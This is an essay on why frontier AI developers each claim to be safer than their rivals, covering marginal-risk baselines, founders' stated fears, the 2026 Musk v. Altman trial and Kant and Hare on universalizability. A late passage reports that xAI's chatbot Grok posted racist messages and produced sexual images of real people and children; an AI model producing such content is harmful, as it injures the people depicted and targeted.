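# When every frontier AI developer claims to be the safer alternative to its rivals

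## What does it mean to say that a developer is safer than the alternative?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several of these companies began from the same reasoning, that powerful AI will arrive whoever builds it, that its present builders are not careful enough, and that a more careful group should therefore build it too. The general form of this safer-alternative argument is that a company may build dangerous AI because someone will build it anyway and the company is safer than whoever that would be. More than one company makes the argument, and each counts the others among the developers it has to be safer than.

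Frontier AI developers build large models that learn from enormous quantities of text, code and images. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the dangers that most concern the developers. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each member has a safety framework, a set of published rules linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. Every framework covers at least two of the following: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and models that act on their own against human intentions, or that speed up AI research until nobody can oversee it. These harms would hurt a great many people or do tens of billions of dollars of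 damage, and might be irreversible.

Commentators have noticed that distrust of existing AI developers leads people to found new ones. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had just left, announced a new company called Safe Superintelligence. The technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the name to Coca-Cola Classic, the label under which the old recipe returned after New Coke failed. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine recalled that OpenAI had set out to build AI safely and free of commercial pressure, and wrote that "every once in a while it shoots out a new AI firm" with the mission of doing so free of the commercial pressure at OpenAI (quoted in Willison 2024). Jim Nielsen's *How AI Labs Proliferate* (2026) adapts a webcomic about technical standards into a joke in which somebody declares that none of 14 competing laboratories can be trusted with superintelligence, and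 a 15th soon appears.

The joke doesn't disprove any developer's claim to be safer. Adding one careful laboratory to fourteen careless ones could make things better or worse. To find out which, we have to specify what the developer is supposed to be safer than.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of serious harm from a model, or from all models together. Older industries set limits on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

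AI developers have nothing comparable, and they increasingly assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk relative to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers this approach generally sensible. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so an absolute estimate of risk is hard to defend, but a comparison can be informative without one. Developers have used several baselines: a world without AI, models from an earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

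Suppose a poorly trained group is trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Its chance of success is 1% with textbooks and a search engine, and 10% with a company's new model. These figures and the others in the table are hypothetical.

| Baseline | Chance of success on that baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 9 points |
| The best model of 2023 | 2% | 8 points |
| The company's own last model | 7% | 3 points |
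| A competitor's current model | 9% | 1 point |

A reader of the top row sees a tenfold increase in danger and would probably want to stop the release, while a reader of the bottom row sees hardly any change. Both calculations are correct, and the group's chance of success with the new model is 10% in every row. However, the bottom row assumes that the group knows about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it, which Williams and colleagues consider questionable.

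Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. The choice can change how much risk a model is judged to add. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download, uses a post-AI baseline, under which a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. The framework also acknowledges that most current evaluations do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

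A post-AI baseline also changes as new models are released. Once the company in the example releases its model, the baseline becomes 10%, and a rival can release a model that raises the group's chance of success to 11% and truthfully report that it has added one percentage point. After ten such releases the chance is 20%, though each release added only one point. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each developer may instead increase the existing risk by a fixed proportion, the total grows exponentially. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this as a danger of using existing models as the baseline. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that, with a fixed baseline, a developer that holds itself to the standards of 2023 may fall behind others that don't.

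The risk of an AI system escaping human control fits this scheme badly. Weapons and cyberattacks have a history from which to estimate the risk without AI, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that loss of control has none. Without AI, the chance of that event is zero, so the marginal risk over a no-AI baseline equals the absolute risk. The risk can look small by comparison only if one compares the model with other AI.

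### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the safer-alternative argument runs as follows.

1. Others will build the technology anyway, and at about the same time, whether or not we take part.
2. We are safer than those others.
3. So our taking part lowers the total risk.
4. So we may build it, or even should.

Step (1) is the inevitability premise. Step (2) is a claim about differential safety, the amount by which one developer is less likely than another to cause serious harm at the same level of capability. Without the condition of equal capability, a company could count as safer merely because its models were weak. Step (3) is a claim about marginal risk on a competitor baseline. It compares the risk in a world where the company builds with the risk in a world where only its rivals do, and the argument works only if the risk is lower with the company.

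Companies often combine this excuse with a weaker one, that they add only a little risk. The AI researcher David Krueger attacks the weaker excuse in *marginal risk is bs* (2026). He argues that if a laboratory were so badly secured that it had a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, the discovery of a second, equally sloppy laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. A reader objected that nobody defends building advanced AI in this way, because the people who build it believe that they improve the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the institutional use of marginal risk, not any particular person's reasons. The reader's logic is still right, because adding little risk is different from reducing it, and evidence that a company adds little is not evidence for step (3).

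Even if both premises are true, step (3) does not follow. A fifteenth laboratory adds a source of risk, even if it is the smallest of the fifteen, unless it replaces something the other fourteen would have done or changes how they do it. The added risk of losing control of a model could be large. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double that chance.

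Step (3) therefore follows only if the newcomer displaces riskier activity or improves its rivals' conduct enough to outweigh the risk it brings. It also matters whom the newcomer displaces, because a careful company that draws its customers and researchers from the second most careful company leaves the most reckless one unchanged.

People who defend the inevitability premise often argue for a weaker claim, that somebody will build the technology eventually. A company could be right about that and still, by entering the field, bring the technology forward by several years that others might have used to prepare. Step (1) therefore has to include the words "at about the same time", and that part is much harder to establish than the rest.

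There is another gap between (3) and (4), because a company can be permitted to build frontier AI without having a duty to build it. Permission means only that building it wouldn't be wrong, whereas a duty means that holding back would be. Suppose that a company's entry would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%. That might excuse the founders for building it, but it would hardly oblige them to if they could do more good some other way. Even the excuse is disputable, because 19% is still an enormous risk to impose on people who never agreed to it.

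### Which options are on the list

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, argued with several co-authors that there is no general answer to what level of risk is acceptable. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats acceptable-risk problems as choices between alternatives (see also the 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, by Fischhoff and colleagues). The right choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs one considers, so no single number can express the acceptable risk for a society. On this view, people accept a course of action, along with its risk, because they prefer it to the other courses open to them. Fischhoff's article *Acceptable Risk* (1994) gives the example of driving. The same person may run an extra risk to pass a slow car, and on another evening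 put off the trip home until well after the bars have closed, if waiting is little trouble.

If that is correct, whoever draws up the list of options has already made much of the decision. Fischhoff and colleagues called the definition of the problem the controlling factor in many such decisions. *Understanding Risk* (1996), from the US National Academies, describes a case from the 1970s in which analysts compared coal with nuclear power as sources of electricity and did not consider slowing the growth of demand. One may well have been safer than the other, but that would not have shown that the country needed to build it.

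A group with the talent and money to start a frontier AI developer has more options than the two that founders of AI companies tend to present, which are to build AI themselves or leave the field to people they do not trust. Its members could join a company that already builds frontier AI and argue for caution there without adding a competitor. They could do safety research without training frontier models. They could also spend their money and reputation pressing for regulation that binds every developer, or for an agreement among developers, an option that Krueger says marginal thinking leads people to overlook.

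In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the group does nothing and 19% if it founds a company. Suppose it would be 17% if the same people put the same effort into regulation. Founding the company then lowers the risk by one percentage point compared with doing nothing, but raises it by two compared with working on regulation. So step (3) is true if the only options are founding the company and doing nothing, but false if regulation is also an option.

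Founders can give reasons for starting a company instead of pursuing other options. People who have already lost the argument inside an existing company may see no reason to expect a better result next time. Some safety research needs access to the strongest models. Legislators may pay more attention to a company that builds the technology than to outsiders. A company can also press for regulation while it builds, so the choice is between combinations of activities. Any of these reasons may be correct in a given case, but they are separate claims about what the other options would achieve, and neither the inevitability premise nor differential safety supports them.

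How we describe the choice also affects who can object to it. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, so a large total benefit cannot excuse making some people worse off. Frontier AI as a whole could easily fail that test, because some people may gain little from it while facing a 19% chance of catastrophe. One company's decision to enter could pass if we treat the other companies' conduct as fixed, because its entry then lowers everyone's risk by one percentage point. Each company can treat the others' conduct as fixed, even when the others are doing the same.

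### Entry and the decisions that follow it

The discussion so far covers only the decision to start a company, and a good reason for starting one does not by itself justify any particular release. The company must later decide whether to train a larger model, whether to release it, and whether to keep its safeguards as strict as they were, and the options differ each time. Founders deciding whether to enter compare the world with their company to the world without it, but a company deciding on a release can also delay it, restrict access or add protections, and its rivals' models are only one factor in that choice.

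Safety frameworks deal with these later decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks typically set one threshold for identifying a dangerous capability in a model, and another for judging whether, with safeguards in place, the company may deploy the model or train it further. A company can change these rules after it has entered the field. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), one framework at first ruled out any external release of a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but a later version permitted deployment once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

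Such a revision may be reasonable, since good mitigations do reduce risk, but it needs its own defence because the original argument gives it little support. Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker protections. A company that uses this right reduces the promised safety advantage over its rivals that justified its entry. If it undertook always to stay slightly more careful than the rival, step (2) would remain true, but the absolute risk from both companies would rise.

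## What did the founders say about their rivals?

Founders of frontier AI developers have given quite different reasons for considering their rivals unsafe. Some feared that one company, or one man, would control the technology. Others thought their rivals were careless, too eager for revenue, or dishonest in the way they trained their models. Most also offered a remedy, usually a legal structure or a way of working, meant to prevent the same problems at their own company.

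### DeepMind and its buyer

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. Hardly anyone else was openly trying to build it, so they had no real rival to warn against. They worried about the technology itself. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and put engineered pathogens second.

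Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to press reports, it paid between $400 million and $650 million and agreed to the founders' demand that it set up an ethics board. Hassabis later said that the terms also ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. These conditions suggest that the founders thought a large company might misuse what they built.

The conditions turned out to be weak. Google never publicly named the board's members. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for their own legal structure, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI, and that Google had refused. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In 2025 it dropped a promise in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

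### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founding is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, later sued his co-founders and their emails became public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he added, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the message from the court documents.

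In his email, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the researchers were paid as they would be at a start-up. The email is close to a complete safer-alternative argument. But Altman claimed only that AI would arrive eventually, and a group trying to beat Google has to move faster than Google.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the messages that followed. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern the new laboratory and decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. He also thought it best to hold back a public letter about regulating AI until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to everything. The founders therefore considered pressing for regulation, which Altman promised to support "aggressively",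 but they put the laboratory first.

Altman gave no reason in his May email for preferring someone else to Google. Musk gave one at the trial in 2026. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported his testimony that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that remark. The account is Musk's memory of a private conversation, and he gave it in a lawsuit in which he presented himself as the guardian of OpenAI's purpose.

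Emails from the time point to a related but different fear. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he told an aide that OpenAI existed to ensure that no single company or person controlled AI. Musk's lawyer called this danger "concentration risk" in his opening statement, according to Michigan Public (2026).

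Either of the two fears could be justified without the other. If Page really didn't mind human extinction, Google would be dangerous however many competitors it had, and concentrated control would be dangerous even if everyone at Google cared deeply about human survival. A new laboratory reduces concentration, provided it can keep up. It does much less about a rival whose leaders are indifferent to human extinction, because that rival can carry on as before.

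As remedies, OpenAI's founders proposed making the company a nonprofit, so that nobody would press it for financial returns, and spreading the technology widely, so that power would not end up "in the hands of the few", as Altman put it in a draft of the December 2015 announcement. He had also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

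OpenAI's policy of openness drew criticism within a month. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the published emails conceal, warned Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, largely agreed. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share in the benefits. He added that sharing everything was still right for the moment, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Brockman expressed a milder form of the same reservation in March, when a fact-checker from Wired asked him whether OpenAI was giving away all its research.

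Recruitment comes up often in these messages. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. On launch day, as DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman reported that the new staff were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. A reputation as the ethical choice, deserved or not, helps a new laboratory compete for staff against rivals that can pay more. But the founders told one another in private much the same things that they told recruits, so the evidence doesn't suggest that they made the danger up.

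### Musk as the danger

By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could expect from donors. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, they and Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, and Musk then asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and said they feared it too. They told him it was therefore a bad idea "to create a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...". Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying or to keeping it a nonprofit. He left OpenAI in February 2018.

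OpenAI selected the messages it published to damage Musk's case. However, the letter also appears among the court documents, and it criticises Altman. Sutskever and Brockman told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiation, that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and that they wondered whether AGI was truly his main motive. They also admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from raising their concerns about control sooner.

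Musk had an answer to the charge of dictatorship, having written the week before that his control of the company would "change quickly" and that he would have a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay, 2026), reports that he repeated this at the trial and compared the plan to Tesla, where his own stake had shrunk from a majority to about 15%. OpenAI replied that nothing had guaranteed he would give up his majority. The founders had started the laboratory to prevent one-man control at Google, and less than two years later they were accusing one of their own of wanting the same control.

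In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and work harder on safety, rather than use safety as the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. He also expected OpenAI's example to keep other developers honest and open. His reasoning resembles the later idea of a race to the top, in which competition pushes developers to strengthen their safeguards. Brockman made a rare forecast of how developers would compare on safety. He believed that only OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

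The three years ended in early 2021 with the problem unsolved, and by then several of OpenAI's safety-minded researchers had left. The nonprofit had created a capped-profit company in March 2019. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has said it needed private investment to pay for computing power and top scientists. OpenAI completed a fuller conversion in October 2025, which Musk wanted the court to undo, among other things, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. A nonprofit foundation still appoints the board and owns about a quarter of the company. OpenAI does not publish its strongest models, much as Sutskever had foreseen. The lawsuit came to be about whether the foundation's role preserves the original remedy or only its name.

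### Anthropic and the need to be at the frontier

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The company named no rival in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that competition might lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. It proposed research as the remedy, and argued that it had to build the most capable models because many safety problems appear only in them.

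This differs from Altman's 2015 argument. Anthropic's justification could hold even if its rivals were perfectly decent, as long as they did too little safety research and the research was useful to everyone. But it depends on how much of that research requires Anthropic to have its own frontier model, and on whether the research does more good than the harm caused by speeding up the competition. Anthropic acknowledged the second problem. It wrote that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude publicly once the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed.

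Amodei has given several accounts of why he left OpenAI. In 2023 he told the magazine Fortune that his group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them safe would take more than making them bigger. A year later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he opposed selling AI products. He said the disagreement was over how to do it, and he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own. In 2025 he was blunter, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be sincere and honest, because otherwise anyone who works for them contributes to something bad.

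So Anthropic's founders had at least two dangers in mind: a general lack of attention to safety, and untrustworthy leadership at a particular company. The 2023 public statement is based on the lack of attention. The leadership concern is harder for an outsider to judge, and Amodei's accounts, given years later, come from the head of a competitor.

Anthropic also offered governance as a remedy. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. In 2023 it set up a trust whose members own no shares and can choose part of the board, eventually a majority. The research and the trust have continued. Anthropic found the restraint of 2022 harder to keep up, and in March 2024 it released a model that it presented as better than its rivals' on most standard tests. Testifying in 2026, Musk ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead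 of his own company, according to The Verge's live courtroom coverage (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026).

Even OpenAI and Anthropic did not treat their differences as irreconcilable. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, the two companies met to discuss a merger. The trial confirmed the talks, and Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reported them.

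### xAI and the trial of 2026

Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause development of giant AI models. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him at the trial why he had not disclosed his own plans, Musk said it was just an open, non-binding letter that hundreds of others had also signed, according to Lopatto and Robertson.

Musk explained his new venture on Fox News in April 2023. He said that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, by which he meant giving politically acceptable answers, and that Google did not take safety seriously enough. He would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity because humans are an interesting part of the universe. His remedy was a property of the model, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind had relied on the structure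 of the organisation. It is also the least developed remedy. An AI could find humans interesting and still treat them badly, as people do with animals they find interesting, and Musk did not say how training for truthfulness would produce a concern for human survival.

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused them of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and of enriching themselves. He wanted Altman removed from the board and about $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that Savitt called the case "a tale of two Elons" and told the jury that Musk had waited to sue until his own for-profit company was competing with OpenAI.

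On the stand, Musk said that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, but he later acknowledged that xAI was itself a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that Savitt's questions implied Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Asked why xAI was not a charity, Musk said that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial. Lopatto and Robertson also reported that when Savitt asked whether the profit motive threatened safety at xAI too, Musk agreed that it was an issue across the board.

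Musk also testified that xAI had used OpenAI's models in training its own. Savitt asked why he would do that if he thought those models were dangerous, and Musk replied that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice.

On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked the court to let an expert testify about the risk of human extinction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused and told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." According to Reuters, she found it ironic that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company" in the same field. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes the same phrase and adds that people did not want to put the future of humanity into Musk's hands either.

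A person can consistently fear a technology and build it, if building it makes the world safer. But Musk testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it pursued profit, and xAI pursues profit too, so by that test xAI is no safer than OpenAI. To argue that xAI is safer, he would need another reason, such as the honesty of its models, but Axios noted that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted racist messages and produced sexual images of children and nonconsenting adults.

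Altman made the same accusation against Musk that Musk had once made against DeepMind. He testified that the founders had not thought any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman also told the court Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Musk's side questioned Altman's honesty, with help from Altman's former colleagues. Several witnesses described concerns about his truthfulness, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two members of the board that had dismissed him in 2023.

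On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026). Musk said he would appeal and complained that the court had decided only "a calendar technicality". He was right that it had not ruled on the merits, so the dismissal is not evidence that OpenAI kept or broke its founding promises.

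Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter on pausing AI, concluded from the trial that love of humanity had not driven any of the founders. "It's power," he told Axios. But the emails show real fear as well as ambition, often in the same message, and a founder who wants control may sincerely believe that everyone is safer if he has it. Even the worst motives wouldn't prove that OpenAI or xAI had raised the total risk, since that depends on what would have happened without them.

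Musk's remedies at xAI have not lasted well. The company had given up its legal status as a benefit corporation by 2024. It has published the weights of some older models, but when Savitt asked whether the advanced versions of Grok were open, Musk answered "No, but it will", according to Lopatto and Robertson. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In May, while the trial was still going on, xAI announced that Anthropic would take over all the computing capacity at one of its data centres (Ostrovsky, 2026, *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*, TIME). Musk, who had earlier called Anthropic "evil", now wrote that he had met its staff and that nobody had set off his "evil detector". Perhaps he learned something at those meetings, but his reversal shows how quickly a judgement about a rival's character can change, and xAI had a financial interest in changing it.

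### Safe Superintelligence and the case for openness

Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their short announcement criticised no company by name and presented commercial pressure as the danger. The company's first and only product would be a safe superintelligence, so that product cycles and the need for quick revenue could not distract it from safety. The founders also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so their argument depends heavily on being able to tell when safety is ahead.

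Safe Superintelligence had no products, so it raised money from investors, at a reported valuation of $32 billion by April 2025. Gross left for Meta that summer. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that the world could see what it was dealing with, though he still saw advantages in avoiding the market's daily competition. His change of mind concerns safety, because working out of sight protects a laboratory from commercial pressure but also keeps everyone else from finding faults and preparing.

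Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite position for Meta in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), arguing that open models would be safer than the alternatives because many people can inspect them and wide access prevents a few companies from holding all the power. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The French company Mistral, founded in 2023, has also offered open models as a counterweight to an emerging oligopoly, treating bias and censorship as the main dangers, though it has kept some of its own models closed.

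Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025, complained that knowledge of training frontier models was concentrated in a few labs and that scientific understanding had fallen behind. It promised to publish research and code, including material to help others work on safety. It did not quite claim to be safer than its rivals, so it is at most a partial example.

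### When the rival is a country

Sometimes the rival described as less careful is a country, usually China. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent his co-founders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company in 2018, and then to a government project at a date he marked with question marks. OpenAI published the exchange in a December 2024 post, where it also said that the United States must remain the global leader in AI. In July 2024 Altman argued in the *Washington Post* that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape the technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead, partly by denying its adversaries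 advanced chips, and then to offer others a share of the benefits.

The danger here is mostly what a government would do with powerful AI, whether or not its engineers are careful. Many people will find a comparison between governments easier to accept than one between two laboratories in San Francisco. But it supports every American developer equally, so it gives no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, or either to Google. A Chinese developer who distrusts the American government can make the same argument against American developers.

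The inevitability premise also becomes more doubtful. In May 2026, Ostrovsky put the leading Chinese models about eight months behind the American frontier and noted that Chinese companies have been accused of training on the outputs of American models. If they do depend on those outputs, or if Musk was right that China would get hold of whatever OpenAI developed, then American progress speeds up Chinese progress, and a slower American frontier would slow China somewhat too. The size of this effect is uncertain because Chinese companies also do original research, but people who make this argument can't assume that the rival's speed is fixed.

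### Where the founders agree and disagree

| Developer | Whom the founders feared | What they feared | Remedy | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Nobody at first, then its buyer, Google | AI itself, then corporate and military control | An ethics board and a ban on military use | Google never named the board's members, refused DeepMind independence and dropped its own pledge on weapons |
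| OpenAI (2015) | Google and DeepMind, later Musk | Control by one company or person; indifference to human survival | Nonprofit status and openness | A for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation, with its strongest models closed |
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI, mostly by implication | Too little safety research; competitive pressure; untrustworthy leaders | Safety research on frontier models, and a trust that chooses directors | Both continue, beside a large commercial business |
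| xAI (2023) | OpenAI and Google | Dishonest models; the profit motive | A "truth-seeking" model | A for-profit part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Developers with products to sell | Commercial pressure | No products before superintelligence | Sutskever more inclined to gradual release since 2025 |

The founders mostly judged their rivals by character, motives and legal structure. In 2015 they had little else to judge by, because there were no frontier models whose dangers anyone could measure. But founders made similar judgements in 2023 and 2024, when such models existed. Many of them knew their rivals well. Musk had invested in DeepMind before he warned against it, and Amodei, Sutskever and Murati had held senior posts at OpenAI. They had information that outsiders lacked, but they also had old quarrels and were promoting new companies.

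The need for money put pressure on nearly every remedy. DeepMind accepted Google's ownership and resources, and had to bargain for its safeguards. OpenAI gave up its original structure because donations would not pay for enough computing power. Anthropic had to sell its models to keep studying the best ones. A promise made at the founding is therefore poor evidence of how a company will behave when it needs billions more dollars, even if the founders were sincere at the time.

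Two founders can each claim to be the safer alternative without contradicting each other if they mean different dangers. Meta could be right that open models are the best protection against control by a few companies, and Anthropic could be right that its research is the best protection against models that escape human control. They contradict each other only if each claims to be safer overall. Settling that would require weighing one danger against the other, which no founder does in a founding statement.

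Some of the remedies conflict. Publishing a model spreads power, but it also gives the model to the unscrupulous group that Sutskever described in 2016. A new competitor helps if the main danger is that one company will control AI, even if the newcomer is no more careful than the rest. But if the main danger is that competition makes everyone hurry, even the most careful newcomer can do harm.

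## If the argument justifies one developer, does it justify all of them?

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. If distrust of the leading developer justified founding OpenAI, it is hard to see why it would not also justify founding Anthropic and xAI. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call universalizability, the requirement that a reason that justifies one agent's act must also justify the same act by anyone in a relevantly similar position.

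### Kant and Hare on reasons that apply to everyone

Immanuel Kant made the best-known use of this requirement in the 1780s. He held that we should act only on a maxim (a plan of action together with its purpose) that we could also will as a law for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* presents his idea as a procedure. We state the maxim, imagine a world in which everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature, and ask whether such a world is conceivable. If it is, we ask whether we could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

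Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, and the man couldn't borrow money by making one. His plan works only because most people don't act as he does. By contrast, we can imagine a world where everyone follows a maxim of never helping anyone, but Kant thought no rational person could will such a world, since all of us sometimes need help.

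The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare took from Kant the idea that imperatives fall within the realm of reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that Hare believed anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case like it in the relevant respects. Hare treated this requirement, called universalizability, as a matter of logic, so a person who refuses contradicts himself, whatever his moral views are.

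In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. If B says that he ought to have A locked up, he must also say that C ought to have B locked up. Since he can't sincerely accept that, he has to give up his judgement about A. It makes no difference whether C would really do it, or even whether C exists, because B only has to imagine the roles reversed.

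OpenAI is in B's position, between Google and Anthropic. Anyone who says distrust of Google justified OpenAI's entry has to accept that distrust of OpenAI justified Anthropic's, and that distrust of Anthropic would justify a later group's. A founder can accept new rivals much more easily than B can accept prison, and can consistently say, "If you honestly think we are reckless, build your own." Hare's argument therefore need not stop anyone from entering, as long as they grant others the same permission.

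A founder could argue that their company's case differs from its rivals'. Hare allowed this if the difference is a general property that the person would also count in someone else's favour. "We are OpenAI" fails this test because it only names a company, whereas "Our board can dismiss the chief executive" describes a property that other companies can share. That property supports every company whose board has the power, and it stops supporting a company that takes the power away.

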